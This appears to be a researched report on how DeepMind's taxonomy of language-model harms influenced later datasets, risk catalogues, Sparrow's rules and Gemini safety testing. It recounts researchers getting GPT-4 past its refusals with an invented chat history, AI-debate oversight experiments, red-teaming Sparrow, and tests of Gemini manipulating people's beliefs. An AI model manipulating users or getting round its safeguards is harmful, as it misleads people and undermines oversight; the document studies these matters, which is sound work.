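Michael and colleagues could measure accuracy because they chose questions with known answers. The taxonomy covers harms such as unequal access and the loss of creative work, for which no judgment is simply right or wrong, so it would be unfair to compare the two kinds of work only by how many numbers they produce. But the oversight researchers made claims that their data could refute, and sometimes did, as with the GPT-4 debates. Data can't refute a list of possible harms in the same way, because a harm that hasn't happened yet may still happen.

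### One false medical answer, studied in two ways

A ChatGPT user needed hospital treatment for bromide poisoning after following advice on eating less salt, according to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells people they can safely replace table salt with a bromide compound.

Oversight researchers would pair this claim with the correct answer and recruit judges who know little chemistry. One model would defend the claim, perhaps by pointing out that doctors once used bromides as medicine. The other would reply that bromide builds up to poisonous levels in the body. The researchers would then compare how many judges rejected the claim with and without the debate.

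Researchers have run a similar test with claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after hearing both sides of a debate. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Sociotechnical evaluators would first ask who is likely to want advice about salt. Many may have high blood pressure, and some may have no easy access to a doctor. The evaluators would then need to know how many of these people believe the answer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented medical conversations, 5 of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the case, between 11% and 36% thought the inaccurate advice was accurate. Disclaimers did not consistently make people more likely to seek a second opinion.

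That survey recorded what people said they would do, and its authors judged the answers' accuracy without asking a clinician. But other evidence suggests that people have trouble recognising bad medical advice. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

The next step is to find out what people decide to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to identify the condition and choose a course of action. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others were in a control group. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but the researchers concluded that people were better off searching online or using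 their own judgement.

The team read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading information, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2026). Existing benchmarks and simulated conversations had failed to predict these problems. The three models are now old, so the result may not hold for current chatbots, though a worried patient can still give a more accurate model an incomplete description.

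Even this experiment could not measure actual harm to patients, because the patients were imaginary. To find out how many people had been poisoned by following the advice about salt, evaluators would need records from hospitals or poison centres. At the systemic layer, they might also ask whether such cases had made patients distrust sound medical advice.

The difference can affect how much a safety measure appears to achieve. Suppose 200 people receive the false answer and 30% of them believe it, which puts 60 at risk. In an experiment, reading a debate cuts that to 10%, so a developer might expect only 20 people to believe the answer. But if only one user in ten opens the debate, 54 of the 180 who see the answer alone believe it, as do 2 of the 20 who read the debate. The total falls from 60 to 56, a tenth of the expected improvement, even though the experiment measured the judges correctly.

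Debate is mainly intended for training models, however, so it can benefit users who never read a debate. If judges' verdicts help a developer train a model that gives the false answer half as often, about 30 people will believe that answer instead of 60. A study of users alone would record fewer false answers but could easily miss debate's role in reducing them.

### Where the two kinds of work meet

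*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Behavioural experiments on overreliance, one of the methods in the framework's human interaction layer, can therefore closely resemble oversight experiments.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions, saw advice presented as a language model's, and could then change their answers. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, they switched 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy barely rose, from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice came from earlier participants and was right only about 62% of the time. The same data could serve research on both overreliance and oversight. Overreliance researchers would ask why people gave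 up so many of their own answers for advice that was no better, while oversight researchers would ask what help would have let them tell the good advice from the bad.

Oversight researchers have studied overreliance directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system that they knew was usually right but sometimes wrong. Giving these people useful help was difficult. The taxonomy had described the same danger, that people come to rely on a model because it is usually right.

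The 2023 framework was broad enough to include oversight experiments. Weidinger and colleagues covered how well a person and an AI system perform together, such as the quality of code that a programmer writes with an assistant compared with code that two people write. DeepMind's later manipulation study also closely resembled consultancy, since one model with a hidden goal tried to change a person's mind. But many of its questions were about public policy, where the researchers could measure a change of opinion but not whether the new opinion was correct.

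### Does each need the other?

Sociotechnical evaluators need oversight methods because they can't recognise overreliance unless they know when an answer is wrong. A toxicologist can tell them that bromide is dangerous, but an AI system might recommend a treatment based on an analysis that no doctor can follow. Evaluators could then measure how many patients accept the recommendation without knowing whether those patients are relying on it too much. They could wait to see who recovers, but by then some patients might have been harmed.

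Oversight researchers need to know how people's judgments differ, as well as how accurate they are on average. In the DeepMind group's red-teaming study, people from the group targeted by hate speech judged it differently from outsiders. If a developer trains a model on judgments from only one of those groups, the model will follow that group's view of what is hateful, even when it talks to other people. Irving and Askell expected such disagreements to persist even among people who had reasoned carefully, and suggested that a system should recognise them and act cautiously, but someone still has to choose the judges and decide which disagreements matter.

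Knowledge of harms also helps researchers decide where to direct their effort. Careful human judgement is expensive, and more of it should go to catching wrong medical doses than wrong details in short stories. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues gives wrong dosages as an example of how false information can lead users to injure themselves.

None of this gives a supervisor a way to check an answer she doesn't understand. A critic could say that the taxonomy includes false answers and the framework explains how to study their effects, but that both leave this harder problem unsolved. The framework's methods for checking facts work only if someone already knows the answer or can look it up. Adding more context doesn't help, because even a large survey of users can't reveal an error that none of them can detect. On this view, the most important research for controlling very capable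 systems is the kind Irving and Askell asked for, and even an excellent list of harms can't replace it.

The criticism is right that the conceptual work leaves this question unanswered, but it is less fair to call that a failure, since the taxonomy did not set out to cover superhuman systems. The experiments have not settled the question either. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, and in several of the most encouraging experiments the judge was at a disadvantage mainly because the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debate has helped much less consistently when judges had the same information as the debaters but less ability, which is the situation that worries oversight researchers most.

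Nor would reliable verdicts on truth settle what an assistant ought to do, because a true answer can still violate someone's privacy.

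## What influence has it had outside Google?

Researchers outside Google have cited the group's work widely, and some have built datasets and catalogues on it. There is much less evidence that it has changed what companies or governments do. A citation shows only that another author knew of a paper. Using its categories or methods in new work is a stronger form of influence, and the strongest is a change in practice, as when a company adds a test or delays a product because of something the group wrote.

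### Citations and reading lists

The most convenient citation figures come from *The AI risk repository*, in which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere collected published lists of AI risks. They took the counts from Google Scholar on 21 November 2025. For comparison, the table includes two other publications from 2023. Solaiman and colleagues present an evaluation framework similar to DeepMind's, and Renee Shelby and colleagues at Google Research sort the harms of algorithms into five categories.

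| Publication | Citations | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2021 report on language models | 1,106 | 277 |
| DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy | 668 | 223 |
| Shelby and colleagues, 2023 | 194 | 97 |
| DeepMind's 2023 evaluation framework | 139 | 70 |
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2023 | 126 | 63 |

The 2021 report had more citations than any other document whose count the MIT researchers could find. The 2024 report on AI assistants, which had been out for 19 months, was not among the 20 most cited documents, the lowest of which had 122 citations. Many papers may cite both versions of the taxonomy, so adding the two versions' counts together could count those papers twice. All the counts include citations by Google's own researchers.

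*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of Korean safety tests, cites the 2021 report only as background, for the general point that generative AI can repeat biases in its training data and help criminals write phishing emails. The risk categories for the tests come from other publications.

The group's papers also appear on reading lists. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* includes the 2023 framework among ten recommended readings. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* describes 26 publications that classify risks, including DeepMind's from 2021 and 2023. Both lists show that specialists consider the work worth reading, much as a citation would.

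### Who has repeated the three layers?

Some writers have explained the three-layer framework to new audiences. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, used it in an article about how generative AI might help people write malicious code, radicalise others or plan attacks. According to the article, evaluators should study what malicious groups want, how readily they adopt new technology and how their members influence one another. At the human interaction layer, the article therefore focuses mainly on people who might use a system to harm others, whereas DeepMind's researchers had written mostly about people the system might harm.

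The article also repeats the 2023 survey's figures but swaps the shares for human interaction and systemic impact, which Google DeepMind (2023) gave as 9.1% and 5.3% respectively. The mistake doesn't affect CREST's main point, that most evaluations test only what a model can do.

Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Barbara Plank changed the framework more. Their paper, a different *Position* from the one on measurement theory, argues that researchers should preserve disagreements among the people who label data. They matched each of the framework's layers to a period in the history of language software. In their account, researchers tested capabilities before the 1990s, paid more attention to human interaction once the web brought such software into everyday life, and now have to consider systemic impact because of chatbots like ChatGPT.

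Unlike this history, the original framework does not put its layers in chronological order. Xu and colleagues also placed research on bias in the human interaction layer, whereas DeepMind's framework places stereotypes in a model's output in the capability layer. They therefore used the framework to organise their own argument rather than to carry out an evaluation.

### How did Do-Not-Answer turn the taxonomy into test prompts?

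A clearer case of adoption is Do-Not-Answer, a public set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should not simply obey. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) started from the six risk areas in the 2021 report and repeated much of its explanation of how each kind of harm arises. They worked at the company LibrAI, the University of Melbourne and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

They kept five areas and dropped the sixth, which covers automation, unequal access and environmental harm. Their reason was that the models they were testing handled only text and could not operate other software. This is not very convincing, since a text-only model still uses electricity and can take work from a copywriter. A better reason would have been that nobody can detect either effect by reading a model's reply to one question.

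Wang and colleagues divided the five areas into 12 types of harm and 61 specific risks, then asked GPT-4 to write 10 to 20 questions or question templates for each risk. GPT-4 tended to refuse, even when they explained that the questions were for research. So they invented a chat history in which GPT-4 had already listed the kinds of questions an assistant should not answer and given examples. When they then asked for more examples, it usually supplied them.

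Some of the results were templates with a gap for an ethnic group or a person's name, which the researchers filled in. Others were too innocent, such as "How can I scare someone?", which might come from an adult who wants to play with a child. The researchers removed such questions or added a dangerous context to them.

| Risk area from the 2021 report | Prompts | Subjects of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
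| Information hazards | 248 | Sensitive information about organisations or governments (136); private information about people (112) |
| Malicious uses | 243 | Illegal activities (132); unethical or unsafe actions (71); disinformation (40) |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 176 | Stereotypes and discrimination (95); toxic language (53); adult content (28) |
| Misinformation harms | 155 | False or misleading information (92); advice in fields such as medicine and law (63) |
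| Human-computer interaction harms | 117 | Mental health crises and overreliance (67); treating the chatbot as human (50) |

The researchers gave every prompt to six models and had three people judge each of the 5,634 replies. A reply could count as safe if the model refused, challenged a false assumption in the question, or gave general advice with a suitable warning. Llama 2 gave 3 harmful replies, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85. The models date from 2023, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

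### What did the taxonomy lose and gain as a test?

The prompts in Do-Not-Answer cover less than the DeepMind risk areas they came from. DeepMind's first area includes worse performance for some languages and social groups, but none of Do-Not-Answer's 12 types of harm does. The taxonomy's misinformation area includes false answers to ordinary questions, while Do-Not-Answer uses questions that are themselves risky. A model can pass by declining to answer these, yet might still invent a court case when a lawyer asks it for a precedent.

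Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, because the dataset has no harmless questions to test for excessive caution. They also used only English questions and asked each one in isolation.

Starting from DeepMind's taxonomy helped Wang and colleagues notice one kind of harm that other researchers had missed. In an earlier dataset, BeaverTails, annotators had marked replies as safe even when the model claimed to feel lonely or to read books. Wang and colleagues thought such claims could lead to emotional manipulation. The taxonomy's fifth area covered this concern, and all three of Llama 2's harmful replies were human-like responses that might encourage a user to rely on it too much.

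Other researchers have since reused Do-Not-Answer. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) takes both its prompts and a small classifier that Wang and colleagues had trained to judge replies cheaply. The classifier was right about 98.1% of the time when it sorted replies into harmful and harmless. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 193 of the 5,634 replies were harmful. A program that called every reply harmless would have been right 96.6% of the time:

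(5,634 − 193) ÷ 5,634 ≈ 0.966

The influence may extend to software that blocks dangerous requests. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes such a filter for small models that run on a user's own device. Its dataset has 2,440 prompts, with 40 for each category, which makes 61 categories. Do-Not-Answer has the same number, which suggests but does not prove that the categories came from there. Half of the prompts are ones a model should answer, so a filter that blocked everything would be wrong half the time. This corrects the main weakness of Do-Not-Answer.

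Other researchers have also adopted AnthroBench, the group's test of human-like behaviour.

### How did MIT absorb the papers into a larger catalogue?

The most extensive adoption is in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To sort the risks by type of harm, Slattery and colleagues started from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy and revised it wherever the risks did not fit. They chose it because its categories were among the most comprehensive, and because it and its related papers were among the most cited in the review.

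Many risks did not fit DeepMind's six areas. The most common of these concerned failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on the systems themselves, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. The MIT researchers revised the list several times and settled on seven domains with 24 subdomains. Six of the domains correspond closely to DeepMind's areas. The seventh covers failures of AI systems, such as unreliable performance in unfamiliar situations and the pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones.

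That seventh domain is now the largest, with 26% of the risks that the researchers could classify. They found only 13 of their 24 subdomains in the 2022 taxonomy. Those 13 contain about 57% of the classified risks, so the taxonomy left out many problems that other authors described. It was still broader than most lists, which covered 8 subdomains on average. The 2023 paper covered 15 and the 2024 report on assistants covered 16. No document covered all 24.

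The DeepMind taxonomy seems to have shaped how the catalogue divides up the subject. Misinformation accounts for just 5% of the classified risks and human-computer interaction for 7%, yet each has its own domain. Researchers grouping the risks from scratch might have put both under broader headings. The MIT researchers acknowledged that their method has this effect, because the framework they start with influences how they see everything else. They based a second classification, of what causes each risk and when it occurs, on a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy that has no connection with DeepMind.

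The database does not always reflect the group's work accurately. In February 2026, MIT published an article on the report by Gabriel and colleagues, part of a series about the documents in the database. The article lists environmental damage and coordination problems between assistants among the report's risks, but MIT left environmental harm and multi-agent risks blank for that report in the table of subdomains. A single reviewer classified each risk, which makes such omissions more likely.

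### Is there evidence of influence on policy?

A citation in a government document could matter more than hundreds in academic papers, because companies may have to follow it. MIT's catalogue includes two important documents of this kind: a 2024 framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The MIT researchers treated them as separate frameworks and compared each with the same seven domains.

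| Document | Domains covered | Domains not covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy | 6 | Failures of AI systems |
| NIST, 2024 | 7 | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 5 | Misinformation; human-computer interaction |

NIST's list includes every subject in DeepMind's taxonomy and more. The overlap could mean that NIST borrowed from DeepMind or that both drew on the same research. The International AI Safety Report lacks two of DeepMind's six areas, so it probably did not adopt the whole taxonomy, though it may have used parts of it.

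Stronger evidence of influence would be a citation for a specific point, or the use of a feature found in few other publications, such as the evaluation framework's three layers. The same test applies to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Covering manipulation, for example, would not be enough to show that DeepMind influenced the code, because many others have written about the subject.

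The MIT catalogue could bring the group's categories into policy indirectly. It suggests that regulators use it to define words like "harm" and "risk" more precisely, including when they apply the EU's AI Act. This does not show that any regulator has done so.

Some evidence also suggests that policymakers have had other priorities. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that initiatives to govern AI have put too much emphasis on technical safety and catastrophic risks. If that is right, much of the taxonomy, including its coverage of discrimination and poor working conditions, has had less effect on policy than its many citations might suggest.

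### What do other laboratories and test designers use?

Other AI companies have published their own lists of harms. According to Ai2, OpenAI's system for filtering content has five main categories (sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment), and Anthropic sorted an early set of attacks on its models under 20 labels. Meta used three broad categories in its safety checks for Llama 2 (criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice). None of these lists has a category for emotional dependence on a chatbot or environmental damage, both of which DeepMind's 2023 list includes.

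The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. A content filter examines one message at a time, so it has no use for a category like lost jobs. The same companies' frameworks for catastrophic risk are narrower still. The first version of OpenAI's covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act autonomously. These documents show that the companies did not adopt DeepMind's categories as a common standard, but their staff may have consulted the taxonomy or cited it in the system cards that accompany new models.

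Academic researchers also have many alternatives to DeepMind's categories. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) lists Do-Not-Answer alongside other safety datasets that have their own categories. BeaverTails, for instance, has 14 types of harm and 330,000 question-answer pairs, about 350 times the number of prompts in Do-Not-Answer. Reuel and colleagues' 2025 study of what developers evaluate used the seven base-system categories from Solaiman and colleagues, not DeepMind's.

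The Korean project is a particularly clear example, because its designers chose among several taxonomies. Lim and colleagues defined 35 risk factors. They adapted 30 from AIR 2024, a separate classification of AI risks, and five from MIT's catalogue. Those five are:

- worse jobs and greater inequality
- the devaluation of human effort
- competition between developers
- overreliance on AI
- the loss of human autonomy

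According to MIT's comparison, the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy already included three of these: effects on jobs, devaluation of human effort, and overreliance. DeepMind's work may therefore have influenced the Korean tests through MIT, but it accounts for at most a small part of them.

### Has anyone changed what they do?

The Korean tests also come closest to showing an effect on a company outside Google. Kakao, a large Korean technology company, tried them on its commercial models, so another developer's safety test included a few questions with a possible link to DeepMind's taxonomy. Lim and colleagues wrote that the results were used to improve the dataset, but they did not report that Kakao changed a model or delayed a product.

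Similarly, the Do-Not-Answer paper shows how six existing models behaved, but not whether anyone later made one safer. The dataset was designed to help people release safer open-source models at low cost, and a developer could easily use its prompts that way. To show that the prompts changed practice, researchers would need a developer's records from before and after it started using them, or an account from someone involved in the decision to use them.

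Even real influence is hard to document. An engineer who adds a privacy test after reading the taxonomy may never say so publicly. Citation counts can miss influence inside companies completely, and they can overstate influence on academic research because many citations are only passing references.

### Why is the influence hard to attribute?

Other researchers had already described many of the same harms. When it released the 2021 report, Google DeepMind (2021) wrote that the classification built on work published the same year by Bommasani, Bender, Patterson and their respective colleagues. Bender and her co-authors had warned about biased training data, the environmental harm of large models, and people mistaking fluent text for understanding. Bommasani and a large group at Stanford had discussed misuse, inequality and economic effects. A developer who began testing for bias in 2022 could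 have got the idea from any of these papers.

DeepMind's main contribution was to bring these concerns together in one organised list and explain how each harm arises. Its influence is therefore easy to recognise in work that reuses the list or the explanations. Wang and colleagues cited the taxonomy, kept its areas and repeated its explanations, so there is little doubt that their categories came from it. A general belief that language models can be unfair is much harder to trace to a source.

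The evaluation framework's influence is also hard to trace, because Solaiman and colleagues had made a similar division a few months before it appeared. Xu and colleagues cited both groups when they argued that evaluators must look beyond a model's capabilities. Slattery and colleagues also wrote that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems, but they cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for this. DeepMind's researchers had used her ideas too, so the similarity may come from a shared source.

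DeepMind's influence is also hard to separate from that of the rest of Google. Shelby and her colleagues at Google Research published their five categories of harm separately from DeepMind's taxonomy, and Shelby later co-wrote the 2024 report on assistants. If another company adopted those categories, that would be evidence of Google's influence but not necessarily of DeepMind's.

Without the DeepMind papers, the MIT researchers would probably still have built a catalogue, since they wanted to combine dozens of competing lists and DeepMind's was only one of them. They could have started from the categories by Shelby and colleagues, which cover unfair representation, unfair allocation of resources, poor service for some groups, harm between people, and harm to society. The catalogue might then have had much the same 1,725 risks but no separate domain for interactions between a person and a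 chatbot.

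## Has it changed what Google builds?

DeepMind released its taxonomy of harms together with Gopher in December 2021, but the taxonomy can't have had much effect on the model, because DeepMind had trained it around the end of 2020, soon after the first workshops for the taxonomy. Gopher influenced the taxonomy more, since Weidinger and her co-authors used the model's failures as evidence. Rae and colleagues reported that some of these failures, including stereotypes, repetition and confident mistakes, persisted in models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters.

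In the same announcement, they described the third paper released that day as building on Gopher and the taxonomy. That paper introduced RETRO, a model that searches a large collection of text for relevant passages and uses them to predict the next words. RETRO performed about as well as an ordinary model with ten times as many parameters, so it took less energy to train. Researchers could also compare its output with the retrieved passages to see where a statement came from. These features relate to two of the taxonomy's areas, environmental harm and misinformation. But any company would want a cheaper and more accurate model, so one sentence in an announcement is weak evidence that the taxonomy shaped RETRO's design.

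### Which risks did Sparrow's rules address?

The link is clearer for Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind presented in September 2022. Amelia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, also co-wrote the taxonomy, as did her co-authors Weidinger, Rauh, Gabriel and Isaac. The paper cites the 2021 report as a source for the harms that Sparrow's rules were meant to prevent.

Sparrow had 23 rules. DeepMind asked people to compare its answers and to try to trick it into breaking a rule. It used their judgements to train one model to predict which answers people would prefer and another to predict whether an answer broke a rule. DeepMind then trained Sparrow to score well on both models.

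| Area of the taxonomy | Risks | Matching rules, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes; offensive language | Make no harmful generalisations about groups; do not threaten, insult or express hatred |
| Misinformation harms | False beliefs; bad medical or legal advice | Say only what could plausibly be true; give no medical, legal or financial advice |
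| Human-computer interaction harms | Anthropomorphism | Do not claim a body, a human identity, feelings or friendships |

The other three areas had looser matches or none. Rules about what a chatbot may write can't limit how much electricity it uses or how many jobs it replaces.

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the model it was based on. Yet the researchers found that Sparrow could still show bias across many answers. Judging answers one at a time would not reveal that a model stereotypes nurses by calling every one of them "she", because a single answer that calls a nurse "she" breaks no rule.

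DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public, though Anthropic adapted some of Sparrow's rules in 2023 for the written principles it used to train Claude. Sparrow is therefore evidence that the taxonomy influenced how DeepMind trained an experimental model, but not that the rules carried over to Gemini.

### What do the Gemini model cards cover?

A model card is a short document about how a developer built and tested a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six kinds of content that the company's policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. Google (2026) wrote that experts inside and outside the company help develop such policies, and that research guides its approach to risk.

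Several of these policies resemble entries in the taxonomy, but the card doesn't cite the taxonomy as their source. Companies had reasons, including legal ones, to block hate speech and child abuse material long before 2021.

| Area of the taxonomy | What the Gemini 3 Pro card covers | Subjects without reported safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Hate speech, harassment, safety in several languages | Stereotypes, unequal performance for social groups |
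| Information hazards | Information useful for weapons | Leaks of private data |
| Misinformation harms | Medical advice; false answers, as a known limitation | Whether users believe false answers |
| Malicious uses | Cyberattacks, weapons, misuse for manipulation | Fraud, surveillance |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Manipulation of users | Human-like claims, emotional dependence |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | A general statement that Google's chips are efficient | Energy used, effects on jobs |

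Most of the results are from the capability layer. The company ran automated tests, and specialist teams outside the development team tried to make the model fail. It also listed possible deterioration in long conversations among the model's main risks, but the published safety scores don't show how large the problem is.

Human-like self-presentation is missing from the card and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the September card for a later model. Both cards include a score for "tone", but no measure of whether Gemini claims to have feelings or a childhood. Sparrow's rules covered such claims in 2022, and AnthroBench gave Google a way to count them in 2025. Google may still check for them privately. It mentions unlisted "desiderata", or desired behaviours, and its red-teamers looked for problems beyond the six policies.

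The scores are hard to interpret because each shows only the change from an earlier model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the multilingual safety score worsened by 5.4 percentage points, which Google DeepMind called a slight regression. The card gives no starting figure, so the share of answers flagged could have risen from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Readers can't add up the changes from one card to the next, because the company keeps revising its tests and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable.

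The speed of releases makes it harder to evaluate the outer layers. The *Model cards* index on Google DeepMind's website had 16 Gemini entries dated between January and 5 November 2026, about one every three weeks. The entries for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash are 20 days apart. Researchers can't study users' attachment to each model for a year before its successor is released. They could study people who use the Gemini app through several versions, but a card for a single model has no obvious place for the results.

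### How did manipulation enter the Frontier Safety Framework?

Google DeepMind assesses the most serious risks from its models under a separate set of procedures, the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google DeepMind tests how close the model is to each level. The framework first appeared in May 2024, and in September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Google DeepMind, 2025).

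This addition has the best-documented connection to the group's research. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it had based its account of manipulation risks on a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. El-Sayed and several co-authors, including Arianna Manzini and Shannon Vallor, had also worked on the report on AI assistants. Google DeepMind (2026) added in March that its manipulation evaluations, including the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, were the foundation for how it tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

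But the company adopted only part of the concept. El-Sayed and colleagues had distinguished process harms from outcome harms. If an assistant frightens a woman into seeing a doctor, who finds an illness in time, the outcome is good, but the assistant has caused a process harm by bypassing her reasoning. The framework counts only outcome harms, such as financial loss, injury or damage to democracy, whereas the 2024 report on assistants had treated the loss of autonomy as a wrong in itself.

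Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a "threat actor" exploits a model to cause harm. The 2024 report gives the example of a fitness assistant that manipulates users to keep them engaged. That case involves no threat actor, so it falls outside the framework's definition. Google's other safety practices may cover it, since Google DeepMind uses the framework for severe risks and relies on those practices for the rest.

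The tests led to no restrictions on Gemini 3 Pro under the framework. Google DeepMind found that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. The research changed what the company tests, but these results don't show any effect on the model itself.

Google DeepMind now gives manipulation more space. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, devotes about 15 pages to it, including a section on independent testing. Google released another model within weeks of Argon, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

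Other parts of the framework resemble the group's work without crediting it. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company wrote that its updated method more directly assessed the harm a model might add in the real world, instead of focusing on capability in isolation. This is close to the central argument of the 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, but Google DeepMind attributed the update to experience with earlier versions, work with outside experts and developing practice across the field. Version 3.1 also mentions unspecified "internal risk taxonomies" as a source for identifying risks.

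Some evidence in the Gemini 3 Pro report comes from the human interaction layer. To estimate whether AI helps novices do dangerous biological work, Google DeepMind considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. Some participants had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. The company gave the sociotechnical reason that tests of a model are highly uncertain proxies for real harm, especially when a task requires practical laboratory skill. The trial used an earlier Gemini model, so it was only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

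For the systemic layer, the company described how AI that automates research could concentrate economic power or advance faster than institutions can adapt. It did not try to quantify these effects because it had no historical data on them.

### What can't outsiders see?

According to the Gemini 3 Pro card, staff carried out ethics and safety reviews before the release. The card doesn't give their findings, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing serious, found a problem that engineers fixed, or raised an objection that managers overruled.

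Published cards also describe only models that Google released. If an ethics review had stopped a model, there would probably be no card for it, so readers can't tell from the cards whether reviews ever stop a release. A delay caused by a review is just as hard to detect, because outsiders rarely know the original release date or whether engineering problems caused the change. To find out whether reviews affect releases, an auditor would need the reviewers' recommendations, the managers' decisions and the dates of both.

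Child safety testing is the one partial exception. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which implies that a failure could have blocked the release. This test therefore seems to have had consequences of the kind the 2023 paper recommended. But the card doesn't specify the thresholds or mention any version that failed.

Even the cards have not always appeared on time. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite its promises to governments about transparency. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had gone through "assurance evaluations" before release and that more information was coming. A week later, Google still had not published a card. The card it eventually published was six pages long, and at least one AI governance expert called its safety information "meager", Fortune reported.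 Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report.

The 2023 paper recommended assurance tests, but it is unclear whether Google adopted them because of the paper or was already using them.

### Can employees judge their employer's products?

A Google employee who studies the harms of Gemini helps to define what counts as harm, designs the test and interprets the result. Google controls her job, her access to the model and often what she may publish, and it earns money if the model comes out sooner. Even without an order to suppress findings, she can choose subjects that won't cause trouble, such as a rival's model or a risk that Google already plans to address, and the published research will still look thorough.

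Google's history gives her reason to be careful. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been looking for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. The company said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

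At the time, the DeepMind group was compiling its own taxonomy of the dangers of language models, which later drew on the disputed paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and others. DeepMind was then a separate company under the same parent, with its own managers, so the episode doesn't show that anyone censored the taxonomy. But later employees know what happened to two people who led similar work.

Google's executives can also change the standard against which employees judge a model. In 2018 the company published AI principles that ruled out certain applications, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that list on 4 February 2025, the day it published the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, argued that democracies should lead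 the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The revised principles still refer to human rights and international law. Both the framework and the Gemini 3 Pro model card cite the principles, so changes to them may affect even an honest evaluator's judgement of a model.

Commercial competition can affect the standard too. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind may consider rival models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If another public model is as capable and has few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may be correct for one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

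Defenders of the group can reply that someone inside Google has to do this work. Employees can examine a model before release, when engineers can still change it, and can use records the company would not give to outsiders. The manipulation tests, for example, went from research papers into the assessment of a flagship model. The group has also published results unfavorable to Google, including the finding that Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs on policy and finance.

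The 2023 paper called for outside evaluators, tests that developers can't see, and the power to delay or suspend a system. Critics who want Google to accept more outside control can cite the company's own employees.

This is a good argument for employing such people, but a weaker one for trusting Google's conclusions, because access makes research better informed but not independent. Outside testers with enough access could be both well informed and independent, and Google has taken some steps towards this. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind hired specialist groups that used their own methods, and it considered their findings when deciding whether the model had reached a critical level. But the company chose the groups, they tested a slightly earlier version, and its published summary of their work on chemical and biological risks does not name them. According to the AI Agent Index, a database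 of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google also mentions outside red-teamers for the Gemini app without identifying them.

### What does the DeepMind Institute add?

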